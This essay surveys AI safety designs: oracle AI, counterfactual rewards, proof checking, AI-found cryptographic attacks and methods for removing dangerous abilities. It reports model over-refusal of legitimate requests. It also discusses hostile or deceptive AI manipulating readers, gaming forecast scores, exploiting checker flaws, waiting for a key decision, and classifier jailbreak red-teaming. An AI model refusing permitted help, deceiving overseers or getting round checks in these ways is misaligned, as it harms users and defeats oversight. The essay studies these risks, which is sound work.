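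A list that is safe in Armstrong and O'Rourke's sense contains no answer that leads to the system's release. A hospital must also remove drugs that would harm the patient from its list, since a hostile system choosing among 32 unvetted plans would pick one worth −94 on average. Limiting the answers gives only partial protection against misuse, because a thief could learn from five bits which of 32 parts of a program contains a flaw, even though five bits are too few to encode a working attack.

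The operator also needs a way to score the choice. If the system picks the share that will perform best from a list of |L| companies, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the reward

R = (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1),

where r is the rank that the chosen share actually achieves. The best share earns 1 and the worst earns 0. Some choices have no such ranking. To judge advice on which research project to fund, they propose funding the recommended project and a random one from the list, then rewarding the system for the difference. The funder pays for the second project mainly to find out whether the advice was any good.

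### Forecasts that make themselves true

Investors who hear that a share will rise may buy it, which makes the price rise. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes a respected system that predicts a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors lose confidence and the company fails, perhaps only because of the forecast. Rewarding a system for accuracy encourages such forecasts. For the low-bandwidth oracle, Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer doesn't depend on whether anyone hears it.

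Forecasts can do this kind of damage even if the system has no motive. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a cancer centre that reserves radiotherapy for the patients a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond to it best. They then die even sooner, and the model looks at least as good as before at telling long survivors from short ones.

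Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that if a model's probabilities are correct both before and after doctors start using it, the model has changed no outcomes and was useless for their decisions. A useful medical forecast therefore has to affect the outcomes it predicts. A designer can only hope to remove the system's motive to exploit that influence.

### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

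The counterfactual oracle, Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, removes this motive through the way it pays rewards. With a small probability ε, chance decides that nobody will ever see the answer. An automatic system then waits for the outcome, compares it with the answer and pays the reward. In all other cases the oracle gets nothing and is shut down before anyone reads what it wrote. The reward is

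R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it, F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer and S is a score for accuracy. With the common score −(F − o)², the expected reward is

−ε × [variance of F + (mean of F − o)²],

with the mean and variance taken over the cases in which the answer stays hidden. An answer that nobody reads can't affect F, so the oracle can't change either of them. It can raise its reward only by moving o closer to the mean, which is the honest forecast. A manipulative answer would work only on readers, and whenever there are readers the reward is zero.

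Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with 26 fictional companies and a small neural network that had to forecast their profits. If nobody sees the forecast, the companies earn 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If people do see it, a company earns

0.7 × its unpublished profit + 0.6 × the forecast.

The network learned only from hidden forecasts, and its error on those fell to zero. It therefore forecasts 6 for a company that would earn 6 with no published forecast. After publication, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. Every published forecast is too low by 0.3 times what the company would have earned without publication. The squares of the whole numbers from 0 to 25 average 212.5, so the mean squared error on published forecasts stays at 0.3² × 212.5, or about 19, however long the network trains. The typical error is about 4.4, compared with an average profit of 12.5 without publication.

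The operator can't fix this by publishing 7.8, because the company would then earn 8.9. If the operator kept correcting the forecast in this way, it would approach 10.5, the only forecast for this company that comes true once published. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would give 10.5.

### Is the unread forecast the one people want?

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that the counterfactual answer "describes the wrong world", since it assumes the answer stays hidden and anyone reading it knows that it did not. He would rather ask what will happen once people have read the answer, but then several answers may be correct. In his example, investors will read a forecast of a start-up's chances, and announcing 10%, 80% or 90% would make that figure correct. If the system were free to choose which figure to announce,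 it would be deciding the founder's future.

Heitzig would have the system report a range, set by a fixed rule that leaves it no choice. For the company due to earn 6, the simplest version of his rule gives a range from 6, the profit without a forecast, to 10.5. This assumes that announcing a range moves profits no further than announcing some single figure within it. The forecast becomes less precise as a result. A version of the rule that includes every self-fulfilling forecast gives the start-up a 10% to 90% chance of success, from which the founder learns almost nothing.

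The objection holds for someone who needs to know what the company will earn after publication, such as a bank deciding on a loan, but not for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. City officials who ask how many people the next flood will kill want to know how many will die if nobody acts, so that they can prevent those deaths. Using the counterfactual oracle also loses nothing when the forecast has no effect on the outcome, as with the path of a comet.

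### Who goes without the hidden answers?

The counterfactual oracle learns only from answers that are hidden from users. If one answer in 100 is hidden, the oracle needs 100,000 questions to get 1,000 rounds of feedback, and 1,000 of those questions give the user no answer. Hiding a smaller share of answers would leave fewer users without one, but the oracle would learn more slowly.

Medicine already has a version of this problem. Doctors give aspirin to pregnant women with a high risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure, and the treatment lowers the risk. If developers then use these women's records to update a risk score, the women who were most at risk look safer than they were. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes leaving some patients without a score and using only their records to update the model. Those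 patients get ordinary care, but without a score doctors are less likely to give aspirin to the right ones, so more of them develop the condition.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that hiding the score for some patients is often more ethical than the alternatives, which make it less accurate for everyone. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the total harm need grow only in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients. With 1,000 times as many patients, the total harm is 100 times as large, so the harm per patient falls to a tenth. Hiding scores therefore does less harm per patient in large health systems than in small ones, although the harm still falls on the patients who happened to be chosen.

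### What the guarantees assume

Both of Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs need a system that cares only about the reward for its current answer. If it also cared about later rewards, it could give up some reward now to influence what happens afterwards. A reader of *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's forum post about the designs, asked whether this just assumed that the AI would "play nice". Armstrong replied that the designers set the reward and can make it end with each answer. That determines what the system is rewarded for, but training might still give it different aims. In a later forum essay, *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes call it at least plausible that ordinary training produces such short-sighted systems, but they know of no way to make this more likely.

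The low-bandwidth oracle also depends on people having judged the list of possible answers correctly. The counterfactual oracle instead needs an automatic scorer that the system can't manipulate. Its operators must also never repeat a question after an answer is hidden, because another oracle's answer would influence the outcome used to score the first. A hospital with a patient waiting would find this rule hard to follow.

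The guarantee weakens further when several organisations have oracles. Rubi and Johannes imagine two AI companies whose counterfactual oracles both forecast the price of computer chips. Each oracle predicts a world in which its own answer stays hidden but people read the other's. Suppose two such oracles forecast the profit of the company due to earn 6, and either forecast alone has the full effect on profits. If both give the same forecast x, then x = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6x, so x = 10.5. This is the same self-fulfilling forecast that the design was supposed to avoid. A careful operator can't prevent this alone, because it depends on what other organisations publish.

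### Which questions remain?

The two designs rule out different requests. A list limits the length of an answer, while hidden scoring allows answers of any length but requires someone or something to score them without their being read. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if someone still tests the treatment whenever the answer stays hidden.

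| Request | Approved list of 32 answers | Reward only for hidden answers |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 32 drugs works best? | Yes | Only if someone tests the drugs without seeing the answer |
| How many flu patients will come next month? | Yes, as one of 32 ranges | Yes, for the case in which nobody reads the forecast |
| Write a program that wins a game | No | Yes, because a computer can score it |
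| Invent a new drug | No | Only if an automatic test can score it |
| Plan the response to an epidemic | Only a choice among plans that people have written | No, because nobody carries out a plan they haven't read |

The game-playing program was an entry in *Contest*, a 2019 forum post that offered $1,000 for questions to an oracle that were both safe and useful. Giammona suggested letting the hidden program play against a chosen opponent and rewarding the oracle if the program won more than half the games. The same approach could work for other inventions that a computer can test. Hidden scoring removes the motive to manipulate readers, but it doesn't show that a program is harmless in other respects, so someone would still need to check it before use.

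Doctors often want a forecast of what would happen under each of several treatments, which neither design handles well. The cancer centre needed this kind of forecast. A counterfactual oracle would have correctly forecast early deaths among patients with fast-growing tumours, and the centre could still have withdrawn treatment from the wrong patients.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) explains that asking for a forecast under each treatment creates a new incentive for the system to give a false one. Suppose that treatment A cures 50% of patients and treatment B cures 25%, and that the system's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If it forecasts both treatments accurately, the hospital chooses A and the system's average score is −0.69. If it instead forecasts that A cures only 20%, the hospital chooses B. The system's accurate forecast for B then scores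 −0.56 on average, because B's results are easier to predict. The system gets a better score by steering patients to the worse treatment, and its false forecast for A doesn't lower that score because nobody receives A.

Hudson's remedy is to ask two systems and give each its own score minus the other's. Switching to an easily predicted treatment then raises both scores equally, so neither system gains from it. If one understates the benefit of A, the other can score higher by reporting it truthfully. In an experiment with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes, models trained this way became more accurate and led to better choices than models trained alone. Hudson's proofs assume that the systems have the same information, and the experiment used artificial data. If the method works in practice, an operator could safely compare plans, but people would still have to write them.

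### Limits on how the system learns

The research organisation LawZero is trying to keep more of a system's usefulness by restricting how it learns. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns to estimate probabilities from a fixed set of data. Its training never rewards or penalises it for the effects of its answers, and it keeps no memory between questions. Training therefore doesn't require any answers to stay hidden. Some users still go without an answer, because the system estimates how much releasing it would raise the risk of harm and withholds it if the increase is too large. The paper proves that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that is dangerous despite this check, provided such predictors are rare to begin with and training does not happen to favour them. The proof doesn't cover honest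 mistakes or misuse.

The approach still relies on counterfactual questions. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose asking during training how likely an event would be if the system gave each of several possible answers. They concede that getting accurate replies remains an open problem.

They also expect to limit what the public may ask, because an honest predictor could still help a criminal. Users could ask only factual questions, not how people or other agents would behave. This rule would stop someone from asking how an expert chemist would make an illegal drug. If applied strictly, it would also stop a doctor from asking how an experienced kidney specialist would treat a patient.

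## Does checking the answers remove the danger?

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a tedious search, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm the answer with one multiplication. An operator who asked an AI system only questions of this kind wouldn't need to know whether the system was honest, because no false answer would pass the check.

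Let v be the value of a correct answer, s the chance that the system supplies one and c the cost of checking. The expected value of using the system is then

s × v − c.

A hostile system can lower s by withholding answers, but it can't cost the operator more than c. If a correct answer is worth $1,000 and a check costs $10, the system is worth using as long as it gives a correct answer more than once in 100 tries. In the earlier example with m plans, an operator without a veto needed a system that was more likely honest than not, but an operator with a perfect check only has to compare the expected value of an answer with the cost of checking it. However, the formula assumes that a correct answer never does harm.

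### An oracle that may only report a proof

Yudkowsky explored an extreme version of this idea in an imagined conversation between Alice, who thinks question-answering machines are safe, and Bob, who doubts it. Alice starts with a machine in a sealed chamber on the Moon that can only radio its answers to Earth. Bob objects that it could manipulate the people who read its answers. Alice then limits the answers to a few bits and proposes asking which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous AI. Bob replies that a machine with the wrong aims could choose the policy that leads to a hostile AI later.

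Alice then takes away the machine's choice of answer. People write a mathematical statement in advance, and the machine looks for a proof of it from a standard set of axioms called ZF. A simple program checks the proof and outputs only 1 if it is valid or 0 if it is not, and nobody sees the proof.

Bob agrees that this might be safe, but he calls it useless. When Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, has a proof, he asks how that would save the world. He says AI safety researchers spend most of their time working out which theorems they need, so the machine would advance their field by perhaps a month. A machine that could also suggest theorems would help them more, but it might hide a trick in its suggestions to shape future AI systems.

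Even the proof-only machine still has a little influence. It can't get a 1 for a false statement, but it can withhold a proof it has found, much as an oracle can falsely answer "undetermined". It might also exert influence by choosing when to answer, but its operators can prevent this by releasing every result after the same fixed time.

Bob wants a *pivotal act*, something that decisively removes the danger from superintelligent AI. This is an unusually high standard, and a software firm would be content with much less.

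### Could proofs alone be decisive?

*Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, a forum post, tries to meet Bob's standard. It quotes Yudkowsky saying he would be "extremely interested" in a way to save the world with proofs that nobody had to explain to people. He thought developers might be able to build a superhuman theorem prover that didn't pursue goals of its own, perhaps by having it memorise a vast number of shallow patterns. But he didn't know of a theorem whose proof would make enough difference.

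The post's author suggests using such a system to earn $100 billion or more in fields such as finance and materials science. The money would pay for an international organisation that looked for dangerous AI research and persuaded people to stop it. The author says the "first and most obvious" way to gather intelligence with the system would be to attack the most widely used forms of cryptography.

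One reader objected that these were two plans, one for making money and one for spending it. Many capable people were already working on the first, the reader said, and the money was more likely to come from a billionaire or a government. The author agreed, but still thought that a mathematical AI could provide advantages besides money. Another reader warned that people would try to steal a system that earned so much. The author proposed keeping it shielded and offline, so that probably only a state could steal it. But states would especially want a machine that breaks codes.

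In the post, proofs are powerful partly because they can be used against other people's security. Even Alice's machine could do this. Suppose a spy has a coded message and knows what it says, but wants the key to read other messages. The spy can ask for a proof that some key beginning with 1 turns the known text into the coded one, and then do the same for each later digit. A key of 128 binary digits takes at most 256 questions, provided the machine can find the proofs. The spy gets the key even though every answer is true and the machine deceives nobody.

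### How a proof checker works

Since Yudkowsky wrote the dialogue, programs that check proofs have become an ordinary tool in mathematics. One of the most widely used is Lean, a programming language for writing statements and proofs. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, an author first defines an even number as twice some whole number. The two numbers are then 2a and 2b, and their sum is 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), which is twice a whole number. The author has to justify each step with a definition, a rule of logic or an earlier theorem. A small program called the kernel checks the steps and rejects the proof if any of them doesn't follow.

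Human reviewers are less thorough. Bailey (2026), in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*, recalls that the mathematician Andrew Wiles submitted a proof of the theorem in 1993 that turned out to contain an error. The corrected 1995 version ran to 129 pages and took months to verify.

People still have to check that the statement means what they think it means. If the author had defined "even" to include every whole number, the kernel would accept a valid proof of a worthless theorem. The checker can also have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw in Lean, since repaired, that let a bogus proof pass. A dishonest system could search for such flaws, which is a good reason to run several checkers written by different people.

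### What AI systems proved in 2026

Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof. A team of AI agents wrote it in 11 days, along with 29,500 intermediate theorems. The proof fills 13 million lines, far more than anyone could read carefully. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) describes how 1,000 agents later reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours. No researcher directed them, but they received a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the first attempt.

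Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who had funding to write a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem himself, ran the checks on Anthropic's proof. It passed, he reports in a blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026). He didn't have to trust Anthropic or its model, only the checker and a one-line statement of the theorem. He also points out that mathematicians learned "essentially nothing" new from the result, because he was already 99.9% sure that the theorem's proof was sound. He expects more from checking recent research, where some papers rely on results that are only "known to the experts".

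In December, an Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, an open question about rules that move the points of a space in a regular way. Rotating ordinary space, for example, leaves the axis where it is. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every such rule on a Hilbert space, a certain infinite-dimensional space, must also map some smaller part of the space into itself. (In the exact version, the rule must be linear and bounded, and the smaller part must be a closed subspace other than the zero point.) The model constructed a rule for which no such part exists, so the answer is no.

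*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) shows what an outsider can establish. The auditors rebuilt the proof in isolation, without running any of the scripts that came with it, and passed it through three separate checkers. They confirmed that it concerned Hilbert spaces, not a broader class of spaces for which mathematicians had found counterexamples in the 1980s. They also tested whether a checker would notice a forbidden axiom by forbidding one that the proof needs, and the checker rejected the proof.

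Two papers from 2023 had claimed the opposite answer. One was by Per Enflo, who had built one of the counterexamples of the 1980s. Without a checker, most people would have had to weigh his reputation against a company's. The auditors explain that his claim can now be correct only if Lean or its definitions are unsound.

AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, Alice's own example, in November 2026. None of these proofs is a pivotal act, so Bob's narrow point still holds. But they show that people can get reliable answers to very hard questions from a system whose honesty they can't judge.

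The same method can work outside pure mathematics. A software firm could ask for a payment program and a proof that it never pays out more than an account holds. The proof would protect the firm against a lie about that property, but not against a program that also leaked customers' names, unless the firm had forbidden that too. Experts therefore have to state the requirements more carefully, even though they no longer need to read the answer. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) warns that such proofs are "highly sensitive to how you’ve formulated the theorem statement", and that checking the statement often takes human experts.

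### When the correct answer is the danger

A method for breaking a code is one of the easiest answers to check, because anyone can run it and see whether it produces the key. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported two such methods in July. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. According to Cryptography Engineering, the attack takes a few hours on a weaker version of the scheme, so others can easily confirm that it works. The second is an improved attack on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher, but its claimed speedup is harder to verify. Neither finding affected a system in use.

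A thief can run the same check as a security engineer, so checking also makes the system more useful for theft.

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December do affect cryptography in use. The National Security Agency, which handles American code-breaking and protects the government's own codes, urged the owners of national security systems in a press release to switch to newer cryptography immediately (NSA, 2026). It warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they can. New cryptography can't protect messages that someone has already copied. Owners may also have to replace some devices that have codes built into their hardware. A head start for defenders therefore helps less here than with an ordinary software flaw, which an update can repair.

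VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government of unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies hadn't broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. By this account, the Trump administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results. Two days later, Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported that the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause.

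In their joint statement of December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI say that they test what their models can do in cryptography before releasing them, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They do not announce a pause, but they are adding safeguards to keep both their commercial and their internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A proof checker couldn't block such attacks, because a working attack is a correct answer. The safeguards may well also hinder cryptographers who attack codes to improve them.

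The companies cite Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) wants researchers to be careful about how they disclose dangerous discoveries, but not to make fewer of them. People trust a code because it has survived many attempts to break it, so research that finds weaknesses also makes codes stronger. She also does not think that a few laboratories or one country can keep mathematical discoveries to themselves. She welcomes the results Anthropic published in November on lattices, the mathematics behind many of the newer codes. The attack they describe would need an astronomically large quantum computer, and designers can now choose codes with a larger margin of safety.

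Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject. Her argument is strongest if rivals would soon make the same discoveries on their own. If rivals are more likely to steal the discoveries, as the intelligence officials fear, each new result gives them more to steal, and slower American research would slow them down too. A government could also accept her distinction between research and disclosure but still ask for fewer people to work on the most dangerous problems, because a secret is harder to keep when more people know it.

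### When the reviewer knows less than the system

Most questions have no equivalent of a proof checker, so a person has to judge the answer. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI reports in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) that the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

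Suppose that a hospital lets such a physician review the system's diagnoses of 100 very hard cases. A physician who always accepts the diagnosis adds nothing, and one who always insists on their own gets 36 right instead of 83. Now let the physician reject a share r of the 17 wrong diagnoses and a share f of the 83 right ones, and replace each with their own. Replacing a right diagnosis always makes things worse. If replacing a wrong one succeeds 36% of the time, the review changes the number of correct diagnoses by

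0.36 × 17r − 83f.

A physician who catches half of the errors gains about three correct diagnoses, but loses them all by rejecting 4% of the right ones. For the check to help, the physician must be nearly 14 times as likely to reject a wrong diagnosis as a right one. For the emergency cases, the factor is about 8.5. This calculation probably overestimates the benefit of checking, because the cases the system gets wrong are likely to be harder than average. If the system were deceptive, it would also choose errors that physicians tend to miss.

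The review is much more useful if the physician can test the diagnosis instead of comparing it with their own opinion. Someone who would never have thought of a rare disease can still order a blood test for it once the system has named it. If the test is decisive, the diagnosis is as easy to check as 83 times 97. If there is no such test, the hospital may find out whether the diagnosis was right only from how the patient responds to treatment, which may be too late. A biopsy or exploratory operation can also harm the patient, so c in the first formula may include that risk as well as money.

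Economic and political advice is even harder to check. A finance ministry that cuts taxes on a system's recommendation may wait years for the effects, and it never sees what would have happened without the cut. Suppose an adviser picks the better of two policies 60% of the time. The ministry would have to score about 150 recommendations to distinguish this from coin tossing, with a 5% risk of mistaking luck for skill and an 80% chance of recognising real skill. Few governments make that many comparable decisions in a generation, and scoring each one would require knowing how the rejected policy would have turned out.

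Some political decisions also come only once, and a deceptive system could behave well until one arrives. A government that goes to war on bad advice can't then try peace to compare the results. The ministry can check parts of the advice, such as the arithmetic, the quoted statistics and whether the law allows the policy, but it can't check in advance whether the policy will leave the country better off. Alice faced the same difficulty when she wanted to ask her machine to choose between two policies.

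## Can dangerous abilities be removed while useful ones stay?

Checking an answer doesn't help when a user wants a correct answer for a harmful purpose. The developer can instead try to stop the model from giving that answer while still letting it answer everything else. There are four main methods.

| Method | What the developer does | What happens to the dangerous knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Leaves hazardous texts out of the training data | The model never learns most of it |
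| Unlearning | Trains a finished model to lose it | It often remains in a form that further training can restore |
| Refusal training | Trains the model to decline certain requests | It remains |
| Screening | Has a second model block requests or answers | It remains |

When a model's weights are open, anyone can run it without the screen and train it to stop refusing, so developers of open models depend mainly on the first two methods.

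### Leaving hazardous texts out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They listed terms common in papers on dangerous biology and dropped documents containing at least two of them. This removed 8.4% of the documents from the main training phase and 9.4% from a final phase with more scientific text. In a milder version, a small second model reviewed the documents flagged in the final phase and kept nearly half. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

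The test questions covered knowledge related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to rate each possible answer without seeing the others. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on relevant papers, over ten times more than models with the best safeguards added after training. Even so, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing needed to undo the filter costs less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues expect suitable texts to be the greater obstacle, because the collection they used cost more than $200,000 to produce, including its test questions. Once someone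 has published suitable texts, others no longer face this obstacle.

Dropping whole documents from the training data also wastes harmless material. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and parts of words instead. Their models had at most 1.8 billion parameters and were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in. On medical texts, the largest model filtered this way did only as well as an ordinary model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. Dropping whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about a 30th of the computing power. The word-filtered model scored around chance on medical exams but was not noticeably worse at biology or other sciences.

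This shows that a filter can remove a model's knowledge of one field without removing its knowledge of related fields, but this prevents good uses of that knowledge as well as bad ones. The filtered model's answers to ordinary health questions scored about ten times lower for correctness, so a hospital could not use it.

### Hazardous text that the user supplies

A language model trained on filtered data can still use hazardous information that a user gives it. From millions of harmless documents, it learns to find an answer in a passage, follow an argument and explain technical terms. If a user pastes in a hazardous paper, the model can apply the same skills to it.

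When O'Brien and colleagues asked filtered models 1,000 questions about biological threats, the models answered well if they were also given a summary of the paper containing the answer. A further safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous topics prevented this, but none of their defences withstood a combination of attacks.

A model whose dangerous knowledge has been removed can still use a paper that the user gives it. This may add little for an expert, who could read the paper without help. But a novice may not understand the paper, and a strong model could explain it step by step. The gap matters most for models that can search the web, because the user doesn't have to find the paper. A developer could also use this ability to give trusted researchers a model with access to a library of sensitive papers, while leaving the model ignorant for everyone else.

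### Narrow models

A *narrow model* is built for a single kind of task. This limits misuse to that task, so a thief can't use a protein model to find flaws in payment software. The model may still be dangerous within its task, because the same protein model could help design a vaccine or a more harmful virus.

Maiwald and colleagues tried to remove a dangerous ability by leaving viral proteins out of the training data. They trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins, and tested how well each model predicted the effects of mutations. The unfiltered models improved a great deal as they grew larger. The models trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much on viral proteins, but 99% as much on all other proteins.

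The protection was uneven, with most of the performance loss in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and almost none in some other families. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for less than $80 in computing costs, even in the largest model. Most of the relevant protein data is public, so an attacker doesn't have to do the kind of compiling that O'Brien and colleagues rely on as an obstacle for texts. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also have to control access to the models or the data.

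Filtering is also expensive for a developer that wants to serve different customers. A vaccine laboratory needs virology and a software firm doesn't, so the developer would have to train a separate model for each. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) shows how to get several narrower models from one training run by adding small modules to the network. When a training text is about virology, the virology module always learns from it, but the shared part of the network learns from only some of these texts. The developer can later switch the module off. Four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, can be switched on or off in 16 combinations.

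Switching a module off removed about as much ability as filtering did, in models with up to 5 billion parameters. The modules did better when half of the training data had no labels for its field. Filtered models could then predict the unwanted texts as well as an ordinary model can after 85% of its training, compared with 60% for models with the module switched off. Even 60% leaves a lot of ability, although part of it is probably a general command of language. Roland and colleagues did not test whether the separation survives the later training that turns such a network into a chatbot.

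In the three studies that compared models of different sizes, filtering removed more of the dangerous ability from the larger ones. But all the models were much smaller than the strongest commercial ones, and a much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from what it did learn.

### Making a trained model forget

Unlearning would let developers avoid retraining a model. In principle, it could also remove only the harmful uses of a subject, whereas a filter removes the texts that teach both harmful and useful ones. Kale and Harris (2026) tested this in *ConceptGuard* on 68 subjects with both good and bad uses, such as encryption, disinformation and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access). They took 2,583 harmful texts from an existing collection of answers by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, had GPT-5 write a harmless text on the same subject for each,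 and trained models on both sets. They then tried four methods of unlearning the harmful texts.

An AI judge scored the models' answers to harmful requests for harmfulness and their answers to harmless requests for helpfulness. The difference between the two scores measures how well a model separates harmful uses from harmless ones. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

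| Version of the model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Unlearning by gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Unlearning by UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Unlearning by SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Unlearning by RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Trained to refuse harmful requests | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Never shown the harmful half | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

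Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the harmful texts less likely, removed most of the model's ability to help as well as to harm. RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activity on harmful texts and tries to preserve it on harmless ones, gave the best balance, but it scored only half as high as a model that had never seen the harmful texts. RMU separated harmful from helpful uses better in larger models. In another family of models, Qwen 2.5, its score rose from 0.26 at 3 billion parameters to 0.53 at 32 billion.

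The comparison with refusal training is not quite fair, because the refusal-trained version received extra examples of how to refuse. The test also doesn't show whether the harmful knowledge was gone or only hidden. Kale and Harris left out the most serious subjects, such as bioterrorism, so their results apply to harms like fraud.

Other evidence suggests that the knowledge is often only hidden. O'Brien and colleagues found that one such method, circuit breaking, quickly lost its protective effect when they trained the model further on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. Their filtered models were unaffected. A company that adapted an open model to its own documents could therefore weaken the model's safeguards by accident.

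### Training a model to refuse

Developers train a model to refuse by showing it harmful requests paired with refusals. The model keeps its knowledge and can use it for other requests, so refusal is more flexible than filtering. For example, the model can still explain to a shopkeeper how shoplifters work, if it can distinguish the shopkeeper from a thief.

Models often can't refuse harmful requests without also refusing legitimate ones. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) cite an earlier comparison of 32 models in which safety scores correlated at 0.89 with false refusal rates. Their own study examines requests for help getting around rules that don't deserve obedience, such as a housing policy that discriminates against families. They tested 18 model versions from seven model families on 1,290 invented cases, and kept only cases in which a reasonable person would see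 the injustice at once.

The models failed to help people evade a rule in 75.4% of the cases where the rule was unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or where there was a good reason for an exception. Even when a useful answer required no dangerous knowledge, they failed to help 59.6% of the time. More than half of the unhelpful replies discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models helped in at most 10.8% of the cases, and xAI's Grok 4 helped in 58%. But Grok 4 also helped people evade fair rules 33.5% of the time, so it was more permissive but not much better at telling when evading a rule was justified.

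These figures overstate the harm of refusals in one respect. Pattison and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it gives no way around the rule, even if it offers sympathy or a legal route, and a tenant may be better off with the legal route. The model also has only the user's word that the landlord is unjust, and a user can invent an unjust landlord as easily as a cruel colleague. Still, this caution denies help to people with good reasons, many of whom have little power over the rules they face.

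### Screening with a second model

A developer can adjust or replace a separate screening model without retraining the main one. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are screening models trained using a written list of what is and isn't allowed concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that, in tests, the first version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 ordinary ones, and required 23.7% more computation.

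*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage version that needs less computation. The first stage applies a simple formula to the main model's internal activity as it writes, which adds almost no computation because the main model has already produced that activity. If the result looks suspicious, as it did for about 5.5% of traffic, a second language model evaluates the request and the answer together. OpenAI also screens in two stages, but its first stage checks for sensitive topics such as biology, while Anthropic's checks for attempts to get around the safeguards.

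Testers who earned rewards for breaking the system tried to get it to answer eight forbidden questions. In the table, a serious weakness is an attack that got answers to at least six of them, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Added computing cost (previous version = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
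| Previous version | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One model judging request and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two language models in sequence | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

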